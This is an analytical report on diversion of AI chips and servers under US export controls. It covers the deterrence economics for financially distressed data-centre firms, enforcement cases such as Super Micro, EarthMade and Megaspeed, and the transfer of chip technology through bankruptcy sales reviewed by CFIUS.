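Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or an inflation-adjusted sum, whichever is higher; the Commerce Department set that sum at $374,474 in January 2025. For a server sold at $1.5 million, the civil maximum is $3 million. Adding the maximum criminal fine brings the total to $4 million, so the $5 million in the example leaves $1 million for lost business. The maximum could be higher, because one sale can involve several violations, such as an unlicensed shipment and a false statement on the export papers.

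BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in items subject to the EAR. An order would probably put a healthy neocloud out of business, since it could no longer buy or service Nvidia hardware. The threat of one does much less to deter a company that is about to close anyway.

US insolvency law makes the fine harder to collect. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, where a trustee sells the company's assets and distributes the money, penalties are paid only after ordinary unsecured creditors. If those creditors aren't repaid in full, the government collects none of the fine. BIS guidelines also let the agency suspend or defer a penalty for a company with limited ability to pay. That is sensible if the company made an honest mistake and might recover, but it also reduces what a failing company expects to pay.

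If the size of the fine no longer matters, deterrence depends on p, the probability of detection. Nobody knows its value, because undetected diversion leaves no record. Physical inspection has been thin. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across everything it controls, about nine in ten of them after shipment.

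CNAS proposed a register of exported chips and random inspections of them. To be 90% sure of noticing if at least 10,000 chips out of 1 million had gone missing, inspectors would need to check:

**ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229 chips**

To keep that level of confidence for every six-month period, inspectors would have to check about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS designed the scheme to detect smuggling on a national scale, and its effect on an individual owner depends on how many chips the owner diverts. If a firm diverts one server with eight chips, the chance that inspectors ask for one of them within a year is about 0.4%. If it diverts 100 servers, the chance is about 33%, which would deter the healthy firm in the example but not the insolvent one. Inspectors could do better by checking distressed owners more often, and CNAS suggested concentrating on riskier buyers. Tip-offs,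 bank records and customs searches also increase p.

### Diversion without a decision

The formula describes deliberate diversion, but a company short of money can also divert hardware because nobody is checking. Compliance officers bring in no revenue, so their posts are easy to cut. The remaining sales staff may not know that a buyer's parent company is in Hangzhou, or that a local sale in Malaysia has needed a licence since November. The company is still liable, because BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. The threat of heavier fines would do little to prevent these sales, since the staff don't realise they are taking a risk.

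A payment deadline can also lead a seller to shorten its remaining checks. A financially healthy seller can wait for a licence decision or visit the buyer's data centre. For the neocloud with $18.9 million due, a lawful sale that closes a month late may not prevent default, so L could be close to zero for its owners. That gives the firm a reason to accept the buyer's explanation for a last-minute change of delivery address, although ignoring a red flag can count as knowledge under the EAR.

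A seller who needs a fast sale has an obvious option in unknown brokers. One of the brokers 财经 interviewed had gone to prison for smuggling animals. He said he had transported two B300 servers from Japan in March and April without knowing what they were worth. He had expected to earn about 10,000 yuan from each, while the pair would have sold for more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen. His story is hard to verify, but a seller that checked its buyers would not have dealt with him. Stan reports that a Shenzhen vendor also had Russian and Iranian customers, so a seller who loses track of a server can't assume it will stay in China.

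### Whether distressed firms break more rules

Economists have tested parts of this theory on pollution, workplace injuries and drilling, where regulators collect data whether or not they prosecute anyone. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) comes closest to testing the effect of W. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so Akey and Appel could compare subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where protection increased. The subsidiaries didn't produce noticeably more, so they seem to have spent less on pollution control.

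Judson Boomhower studied a change in the opposite direction in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to hold bonds that would pay for environmental damage even if they went bankrupt. Small producers cut output or left the business, and environmental outcomes improved. The result suggests that a regulator can restore some deterrence by making firms set money aside, which amounts to raising W.

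Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injury rates at US companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow, and declined when more cash came in. This is probably the best parallel to cuts in export compliance, because in both cases a firm saves money now by spending less on protection that it may not need until later.

The evidence on whether distressed firms deliberately gamble is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) used 40 years of US data and found that distressed firms invested more when markets were volatile, whereas firms normally invest less. It estimated that this risk-shifting reduced the value of their debt by about 6.4%. But *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) found that oil and gas companies drilled fewer exploratory wells, the riskier kind,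 as they approached distress, especially those with bank loans or debt due soon. Many neoclouds borrow on similar terms, so their lenders may restrain them more than the formula suggests.

None of these studies covered export controls, and they found effects much smaller than a fivefold increase in the risk a firm will accept. The formula measures only the financial temptation to divert, and most managers have other reasons to obey the law, so it doesn't show that most distressed owners will divert their servers. But a diverted server might sell for several times its lawful price, while a polluter saves only a modest amount by skimping on filters. A handful of sellers with a few hundred servers each could also supply a substantial cluster.

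### Prison, lenders and courts

A director faces the same prison sentence whether or not the company is insolvent. Suppose the decision-maker would pay $5 million to avoid prison. If they own the whole company and have no debts of their own, the insolvent firm's limit falls from 74% back to 17%. A salaried manager has even less reason to take part. If the manager receives a tenth of the extra profit, about $110,000 per server, diverting one server is worthwhile to them only if the chance of prison is below about 2%.

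The threat of prison is the best reason to think that the basic formula exaggerates the danger, but it deters some people more than others. A tenth of the extra profit on 100 servers is about $11 million, and the sentence for diverting them would not be 100 times as long as for diverting one. Prosecutors must also prove wilfulness and get custody of the defendant, which is harder if the director lives abroad. A founder who has personally guaranteed the company's loans may face ruin if the company fails, even without being prosecuted. The prosecutions so far give some indication of who takes these risks.

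Lenders can weaken the motive too, because they have first claim on the money. If the firm in the example owed $2 million per server, a diverted sale at $1.5 million would leave the owners with nothing, as a lawful sale would. The owners' temptation is greatest when the debt is between L and D, because only the unlawful price would then leave them any money. Even when the temptation is weaker, they may want to keep the company going for another quarter in the hope that rents recover. They could also try to hide the sale from the lender, but a lender that controls the company's bank account and counts the servers would have a good chance of noticing.

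Formal insolvency brings more scrutiny. In a US bankruptcy, a company generally has to notify its creditors and get a judge's approval before it sells assets outside its ordinary business. The buyer's name and the price usually go on the public record, and rival bidders have an interest in pointing out that the winner needs a licence. Fines can also become easier to collect. In *N.P. Mining* (1992), a federal appeals court treated penalties for what a bankrupt mining company did after filing as a cost of running the case, to be paid ahead of ordinary creditors. A trustee who diverted servers could therefore leave less money for the creditors the trustee works for.

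Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios found a similar pattern in US airlines in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013). Quality, measured by lost or delayed baggage and by punctuality, fell while airlines were in financial distress but improved once they were in bankruptcy. The comparison is limited because baggage handling is very different from smuggling, and an airline in bankruptcy has to win back passengers, which a neocloud in liquidation does not. Still, it supports the view that the months before a filing are the most dangerous, because managers have little left to lose but still hold the servers and can sell them privately. For a small company that closes without filing, that period lasts until all the servers are gone.

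## Documented diversion cases and what they show about distress

Among the ten main chip diversion enforcement cases known by early December 2026, none has a seller documented as a failing business. If financial distress were a common cause of diversion, some of the sellers should have been failing. US officials attributed three of the ten cases to profit or sales. In most of the others, too little is public about the seller's finances to tell whether it was failing. Most of the criminal cases are also unproven, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them.

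### Companies that bought servers to export them

In August 2025, Los Angeles prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens living in the area. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on tracking chips by radio, reports that the pair allegedly used forwarding companies in Malaysia and Singapore to send restricted Nvidia GPUs to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The Justice Department valued the shipments at tens of millions of dollars. The defendants' company, ALX Solutions, was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls, so it was not an established hardware business that had fallen into financial distress.

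Prosecutors also allege that companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not the forwarders who received the goods, paid for them. A supplier who compared the payer with the consignee could have noticed this. A contract clause against reexport would probably have achieved little, because a company that buys chips to smuggle them would sign it anyway.

The case against EarthMade Computer, a server reseller near Los Angeles, is larger. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents about the end users. The servers contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips and high-end gaming chips, according to Rajaraman and colleagues.

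*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods, not buy them, so these payments would have been a reason to ask who the real customer was. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. Another alleged conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them.

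No public evidence so far suggests that EarthMade was short of money. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a federal prosecutor promised to pursue people who endanger national security "for profit", which could describe the owner of a failing company as well as a healthy one. But $176 million in ten months is a lot of money for a small reseller, even if most of it was spent on the servers.

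In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation announced in December 2025, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice. The company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came from China, so the company did not need much capital of its own. Two other businessmen arrested in the investigation faced separate charges.

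Two other cases involved Thailand. In one, federal agents arrested four men in November 2025 over an alleged route from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors allege that about 400 A100 chips reached China this way and that the group received about $3.9 million from China. A flow-down clause, which obliges each buyer to impose the same restrictions on the next one, would have had to be effective in three countries.

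In the other Thai case, no servers were delivered. A criminal complaint alleges that three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. They tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of these contained restricted chips. The purchases had apparently failed by February 2024. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off investigators. The case is some evidence that suppliers can stop a diversion by examining a buyer before shipping, which is cheaper than searching for the servers afterwards.

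### The Super Micro servers

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro Computer, a US server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people: Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Steven Chang, who worked for it in Taiwan as a general manager; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. They allege the three directed a company in South-East Asia, known only as Company-1, to order servers for hidden customers in China. The servers usually went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1 and finally to China.

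Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The manufacturer is not a defendant and has said that the defendants broke its policies and deceived it.

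The seller in this case, Super Micro, was financially healthy, reporting a profit of about $1 billion on sales of $22 billion in the financial year to June 2025. The US attorney at the time, Jay Clayton, said the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". In July 2025, according to the indictment, Liaw urged a Chinese buyer to order 256 servers quickly and "catch up the early market share". If the allegations are true, the motive was growth. Sales staff can want an order badly enough to overlook where it is going, even when their company is financially strong.

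According to the indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as orders from its customer, Company-1, grew. Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China.

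A contractual right for the seller to inspect would not have solved the problem alone, because the alleged scheme involved people inside the seller. The inspection would have needed an auditor whom the sales department could not choose and a test that the machines worked. The replicas were also meant to fool government inspectors. Company-1 faced a check by the Commerce Department in December 2025, and the indictment followed about three months later.

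### Megaspeed: the customer that failed a compliance check

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case and linked the case to Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Megaspeed is not a defendant, has described its business as lawful, and is conducting an internal inquiry.

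Shao, a Chinese citizen, allegedly used his own companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and Chang remain at large. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export-control law, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

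Inquisitr's account, which draws on court papers and the Associated Press, also describes how a customer can get around a refusal. The manufacturer put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. A hold on a customer doesn't help if that customer can order through another company, so the seller also has to find out who is paying and who will run the servers, and require the Japanese buyer to get consent before passing them on.

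Megaspeed, which grew out of the Chinese gaming company 7Road International, had already attracted attention as Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. This gap does not prove diversion, because some chips may be in storage or at undisclosed sites. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

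A supplier can make the same comparison with one division. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the number of servers a site can run is at most:

**servers = available power ÷ power per server**

Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts from the data-centre operator DayOne, enough to power about 1,760 servers if all of it had been available to run them. The alleged Japanese order alone would have used more than half of that capacity. The $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would have bought 5,000 servers at $500,000 each, which would have needed at least 51 megawatts. A customer can forge a lease for that much capacity, but faking the electricity consumption is harder, especially if the seller asks the landlord or the utility directly.

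Megaspeed's finances are mostly unknown. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments for computing rentals. If those accounts are right, Megaspeed was a well-funded middleman buying chips with other people's money, although a company that relies on customers' advances can fail quickly if those payments stop.

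Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, well before the government restricted Megaspeed. An investigation had begun in 2024, and US officials had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed refused to open some boxes, according to a Fortune headline linked in Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The case illustrates how an inspection clause can help even if the inspector never sees the goods, because a refusal gives the supplier a reason to stop further shipments.

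BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List in late November 2026, about 21 months after the server maker's hold. Supplying them with any item subject to the EAR now requires a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place. One of the seven companies is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

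Megaspeed's landlord, DayOne, responded almost immediately. It began contacting its lenders on 24 November and told them it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The same people said DayOne needed to cut the connection so that investors would reconsider its prospects. Malaysia also advised its data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

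DayOne's lenders therefore had influence that the original chip seller lacked. A landlord that depends on credit has a strong reason to remove a blacklisted tenant, but can do so quickly only if the lease allows it or the tenant agrees. The case would test a clause that lets a landlord end the lease when a government restricts the tenant, and would show what happens to the servers, which have to move after an eviction.

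### Evidence from buyers and resellers

Some of the evidence comes from company disclosures rather than prosecutors. Sharetronic Data Technology, an electronics company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed $92 million of servers. Such a disclosure can help show what hardware a Chinese company has obtained, but it is weak evidence about the seller, because the servers could have come from a failing neocloud, a profitable distributor or a supplier with a licence. If a server contains restricted chips, its serial number should lead back to the first sale, and a flow-down clause should then make it possible to identify each later buyer, but only if every company in the chain kept the records.

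Press reports in December 2026 described a reseller offering Russian buyers B300 servers held in Malaysia. The reports do not establish that a sale took place. Shipping the servers from Malaysia to Russia would be a reexport and would need a licence.

Of all the cases, this offer looks most like a distressed sale. The servers were nearly new, they were in a country where owners had just lost their Chinese tenants, and the offer came within weeks of the November rule. But the reseller may be a trader who bought cheaply from an owner that had lost its tenants. In that case the owner would be the distressed party, and it might have sold the servers without knowing where they would go. The offer could also be a fraud, with no servers to sell. A clause requiring the manufacturer's consent to any resale would have been useful here, provided it still bound whoever held the servers.

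### Applied Materials: a rich company that still broke the rules

In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million to settle BIS allegations that it had supplied machines to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without the necessary licences. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. According to BIS, Applied Materials then sent ion implanters, which embed electrically active atoms in silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped them on to China. The 56 shipments, made in 2021 and 2022, were worth about $126 million. The penalty was twice that, the legal maximum.

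Applied Materials had no urgent need for the money from the sales. It earned about $7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and the penalty was less than 4% of that. Under the simple model of deterrence, a company with so much to lose and the means to pay the fine easily should have been cautious. It may have misjudged what the rules required, or thought that BIS was unlikely to act.

The Applied Materials case is only partly comparable with the others. It was a civil settlement about factory equipment, and the company did not need a secret route to its customer. A promise by the buyer not to resell would have been irrelevant, since the problem was the first sale to the end user. The relevant check was an internal licence review that covered the company's foreign subsidiary and could stop a shipment.

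### In how many cases was distress the motive?

The table gives the seller's condition at the time of the alleged conduct. Under "motive on record", it lists only motives that prosecutors or court papers have attributed to the people involved.

| Case and period | Value | Stage in December 2026 | Seller's finances | Motive on record | Check or term tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai orders, 2023–24 | $170m attempted | Criminal complaint | Unknown | Profit | Screening before sale |
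| ALX Solutions, 2022–25 | Tens of millions of dollars | Criminal charges | Unknown; founded in 2022 | None stated | Comparing payer and consignee |
| EarthMade, 2023–24 | Over $300m | Owner indicted | Unknown; large receipts | Profit | Identifying the real customer |
| Alabama route, arrests in 2025 | About $3.9m received | Four men indicted | Unknown | None stated | Flow-down clause |
| Hao Global, 2024–25 | At least $160m | Company and owner pleaded guilty | Unknown; money from China | None stated | End-user verification |
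| Super Micro servers, 2024–25 | $2.5bn sold; at least $510m allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large | Manufacturer profitable | Sales and revenue | Independent inspection |
| Megaspeed, 2025 | Over 1,000 servers in one alleged order | On the Entity List; not charged | Unknown; reported prepayments | None stated | Comparing orders with capacity |
| Sharetronic | $92m | Company disclosure | Seller's finances unknown | None stated | Records of each resale |
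| B300 offer, December 2026 | Unknown | Press reports | Unknown | None stated | Consent to resale |
| Applied Materials, 2021–22 | $126m | Settled for $252m | Very profitable | None stated | Internal licence review |

None of the ten cases has financial weakness as a documented motive. In three of them (the Thai orders, EarthMade and the Super Micro servers), officials described the motive as profit, sales or revenue. The evidence for the first two is thin, consisting mainly of general remarks by prosecutors. The other seven have no stated motive, although Applied Materials was clearly not in distress. The Megaspeed and Super Micro cases overlap, so the ten cases are not all independent.

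The absence of a documented distressed seller among the ten is weak evidence that distress is rare in diversion cases, because only two of them, Super Micro and Applied Materials, have well-documented finances. Even if half of all diversion came from distressed companies, there would be a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that two randomly chosen sellers were both healthy. These two are also not a random sample, since large listed companies publish accounts and small resellers usually don't.

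### Why the record may miss distressed sellers

Most cases become public long after the goods have moved. The EarthMade allegations cover 2023 and 2024, but Lui was arrested in October 2026. BIS settled with Applied Materials more than three years after the last shipment. In the Los Angeles case, the charges came almost three years after the first alleged export. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed such cases from shipping and payment records because the chips reported no data.

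The credit squeeze that put many neoclouds under pressure began only in autumn 2026. If a failing owner diverted its servers that November and the case took as long as EarthMade's, charges would not appear until the second half of 2028. By then the company might no longer exist, and its staff and records could be hard to find.

Prosecutors also have little reason to investigate a seller's solvency. They must show that a defendant wilfully broke the law, but not why the defendant wanted the money. They are also likely to favour large cases with defendants they can arrest. An owner in Johor Bahru who sells 20 used servers to a broker and then closes the company would be a poor target, even though such a sale is close to what the economic theory predicts.

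### Why the record may be right

Distress probably played little part in diversion before late 2026, because AI chips were scarce, rents for new ones were rising and most owners could get credit. Few companies with valuable servers were close to failure, so few could have diverted them for that reason. The lack of cases from those years therefore neither contradicts nor supports the theory that distress leads to diversion.

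The known schemes also had an easier source of servers than a failing data centre. An ordinary-looking company used Chinese money to order new ones from a manufacturer or distributor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found a similar pattern of apparently legitimate companies and shipments through South-East Asia. A smuggler who can get hundreds of identical new machines this way has little need to search for bankrupt owners. If manufacturers screen new orders more carefully, used servers could become more attractive.

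Distress is also hard to hide completely. A company that can't pay its debts leaves unpaid suppliers, lawsuits and anxious lenders, and journalists have followed this industry closely. A defendant who broke the law to save a business would probably mention it when asking for a lighter sentence. Few defendants have reached sentencing, but the guilty pleas in the Houston and Super Micro cases mean court papers may eventually contain better evidence about motive.

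Megaspeed may be a more direct test. Whatever its finances were in 2025, it has since lost its main chip supplier and is losing space for up to 1,760 servers. The Entity List restricts what others can supply to Megaspeed, not its own sales, but under the November rule it would need a licence to sell its servers to most buyers in Malaysia. If Megaspeed owns the machines at DayOne's site, it has until about late February 2027 to find another site or a lawful buyer for them.

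## Technology transfer when a chip company fails

Financial trouble is easier to document among companies that sold chip technology than among those accused of smuggling servers. The software maker ATop Tech was insolvent when a buyer with Hong Kong funding acquired it. The German memory maker Qimonda was insolvent before its patents and documents reached China. Wave Computing, an AI chip company, filed for bankruptcy about a year after licensing its processor designs to a Shanghai firm. Imagination Technologies had just lost its most important customer when a Chinese-backed fund bought it.

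No court or agency has publicly found any of these transfers unlawful, so on present evidence they are not diversion. They still matter because a failing company can lawfully sell much of what export controls are meant to protect.

### What needs an export licence

A company can license the same chip design to several customers and still own it, whereas it can sell a server only once. A licence is therefore one of the quickest things for a chip designer short of cash to sell. The table covers only technology subject to the EAR and buyers not on the Entity List, since export controls extend even to ordinary technology when the buyer is listed.

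| What the company sells | What the buyer gets | Is a US export licence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | The right to stop others from using an invention | No, because the EAR exclude information in published patents |
| Design files and source code | The information needed to make or change a product | Yes, if the technology is controlled for that destination |
| Process documents | Recipes and settings for a factory or machine | Yes, on the same test |
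| A licence to use a design | Permission, usually with files and support | Not for the permission, but possibly for the files and support |
| Engineers' knowledge | Experience, including what failed | Not for hiring, but possibly for what the engineers pass on |
| The company's shares | Control of all of the above | No, except for spacecraft, but later releases to the new parent may need one |

Export controls also cover engineers' work. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if they bring no documents with them.

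The deemed-export rule covers releases of technology to foreign engineers inside the United States, and its application depends on each engineer's citizenship and immigration status. Suppose three engineers visit a bankrupt chip designer in California for a bidder. The first is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, so showing her controlled design files is a deemed export to China. The second is a Chinese citizen with a green card, so he is not a foreign person under the EAR. The third was born in China but is now a Canadian citizen, so a release to her is an export to Canada. Letting a foreign engineer inspect a machine can also be a release if the inspection reveals the technology.

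When BIS introduced its advanced computing controls on AI chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports (releases of technology to foreign nationals in the United States) from their special licence requirement. Older national-security controls on other chip technology can still apply to an engineer on a work visa. If a bidder opens the same files in Shanghai, the release is an ordinary export and the exemption does not apply.

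### The ATop Tech sale

ATop Tech was a Californian company that made place-and-route software, which works out where to put a chip's components and how to wire them together. Some accounts of the case wrongly call it a chipmaker. Synopsys, the largest supplier of chip-design software, sued ATop for copyright infringement in 2013 and won $30 million from a jury in 2016. That was about equal to ATop's peak annual sales, according to trade-press reports collected in Pekingnology's *How China acquires the crown jewels*. ATop filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in early 2017 with 86 employees.

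The eventual buyer, Avatar Integrated Systems, had existed only since March 2017. Its sole director was Jingyuan Han, a Hong Kong-based steel magnate, and it issued shares to King Mark International, a Hong Kong company in which Han had invested.

Synopsys objected to the sale, which it had commercial reasons to question as both a creditor in the case and a competitor. It hired Joseph Benkert, a former Pentagon official, who told the court he expected thorough scrutiny from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for national security risks. He saw a "material risk" that CFIUS would refuse approval.

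Synopsys also demanded information from Avatar, citing CFIUS concerns. On 8 May 2017 Avatar asked for a protective order, which limits what one party to a case must disclose to another. Avatar succeeded, which barred Synopsys from making the requests, according to the lawyer Camille Stewart in *Full Court Press* (2020). The judge approved the sale on 22 May. SemiWiki reports that Synopsys had fought the sale but eventually accepted the terms. It put Han's funding at $35 million.

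Stewart says in a footnote that CFIUS eventually reviewed the sale and approved it. Bennett and Bender (2018) reported in *How China acquires ‘the crown jewels’ of U.S. technology* that the sale went through without a CFIUS assessment, and their investigation made the case a standard example of Chinese buyers using bankruptcy courts to avoid review.

Later events also make ATop a weaker example than it first appears. Avatar kept most of ATop's engineers and stayed in California, and the German company Siemens bought it in 2020. Pekingnology complains that a research institution was still citing the purchase as an example of deviousness four years later. Someone could still have copied the source code while Han's company owned it, but no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

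The transfer appears to have been lawful. The parties did not have to notify CFIUS in 2017, and Stewart writes that ATop's product was not export-controlled when the company declared bankruptcy. Chip-design software has since become a target of export enforcement, as in the $140 million settlement of July 2025. A buyer may therefore acquire a technology before any control on it exists.

### What bidders can learn without buying

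Stewart argues more broadly that a bankruptcy can expose technology to people who never buy it. The company must file lists of its assets, contracts and debts, which the public can usually read. Creditors can question its managers at a meeting. Before a sale, potential buyers may also inspect patents, technical drawings and trade secrets, and those who lose the auction keep the knowledge they gained.

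Stewart argues that losing bidders have an opportunity to take technology, but doesn't identify one who did. The public lists are unlikely to contain working designs. The risk is greatest during the private inspection before an auction, when the seller wants to show as much as possible to raise the price.

According to Stewart, judges can already examine evidence in chambers or order the parties to keep information confidential, even if nobody asks them to. They can also demand proof that the parties have dealt with CFIUS and the export rules. If the answers are unsatisfactory, they can require changes to the sale or refuse to approve it. Stewart also proposes training for judges and a new kind of secrecy order for sensitive technology.

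Keach, O'Neill and Patterson (2022), in *Issues with International Asset Sales*, describe how a judge used some of these powers in the bankruptcy of the telecoms company Global Crossing. The court heard evidence about CFIUS in private and let the parties change the purchase agreement to reduce CFIUS's likely concerns. A Hong Kong bidder had withdrawn because CFIUS might get involved, which left Singapore Technologies Telemedia as the buyer.

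Judges depend on someone else to raise the problem, but the company and the buyer want to close the deal, and the creditors want their money. A losing American bidder has a reason to complain, but Stewart thinks it would probably lack legal standing. Judges may not attend the creditors' meeting. Stewart's proposals include protective orders to guard secrets, but in the ATop case such an order helped the buyer avoid questions about its owners.

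### What the 2018 law changed

Congress addressed bankruptcy sales in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. The resulting regulations confirm that CFIUS can review a deal that "arises pursuant to a bankruptcy proceeding or other form of default on debt". Keach and colleagues point out that the law codified existing practice, since CFIUS had long reviewed such sales. For example, CFIUS approved the Chinese company Wanxiang's purchase of the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems in January 2013.

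CFIUS usually cannot review a foreign bank's loan to a US chip designer, but it can if the borrower defaults and the bank is about to take control of the company.

Most CFIUS filings remain voluntary, but some purchases of companies with critical technology now require one. Since October 2020 the main test has been whether the seller would need an export licence to send that technology to the buyer. If a company like ATop failed today and its software was not export-controlled, its buyer might still not have to file. CFIUS could open a review itself, and a Treasury team searches bankruptcy filings and other records for unreported deals, according to Winston & Strawn's *CFIUS Is Preparing to Block China from Acquiring Magnachip Semiconductor Corporation*.

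A review that comes years after a sale may not recover the technology. China's Suirui Group bought Jupiter Systems, a US maker of video equipment, in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. In July 2025 the president ordered Suirui to sell the company, and in February 2026, when Suirui had owned it for more than five years, the government sued to enforce the order, according to Regulatory & Compliance's *Unsheathing Its Sword* (2026).

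An early review has a cost too, because Keach and colleagues put the whole process at four to six months. Suppose a failing chip designer has a foreign bid of $40 million and an American bid of $30 million, and must spend $2 million a month to keep its engineers. (These figures are invented.) A six-month review would cost $12 million, so the foreign bid would be worth only $28 million even if approval were certain. A four-month review would cost $8 million. If a refusal meant selling for $20 million later, and q is the chance of approval, the foreign bid is better only when:

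**40q + 20(1 − q) − 8 > 30, or q > 90%**

Creditors would often prefer an American bid, which suits the government. But a company without one has a strong reason to look for a deal that CFIUS won't review.

Several kinds of deal can fall outside review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 covers a bankruptcy sale only if the sale would qualify for review anyway, generally because a foreign buyer is acquiring control of, or certain rights in, a US business. If the failed company is German or British, CFIUS can review only the sale of its US operations. Buying a few patents or hiring engineers does not normally count as acquiring a business, and CFIUS does not usually review plain licences.

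### Qimonda and the origins of CXMT

Qimonda was Europe's leading maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, when it became insolvent in January 2009. It had more than 20,000 patents and patent applications and developed its products in Munich and Xi'an, according to a company statement carried by Evertiq. Its best new idea was the buried wordline, which puts the wire that switches each memory cell in a trench below the chip's surface. The resulting design takes up a quarter less area than the older one.

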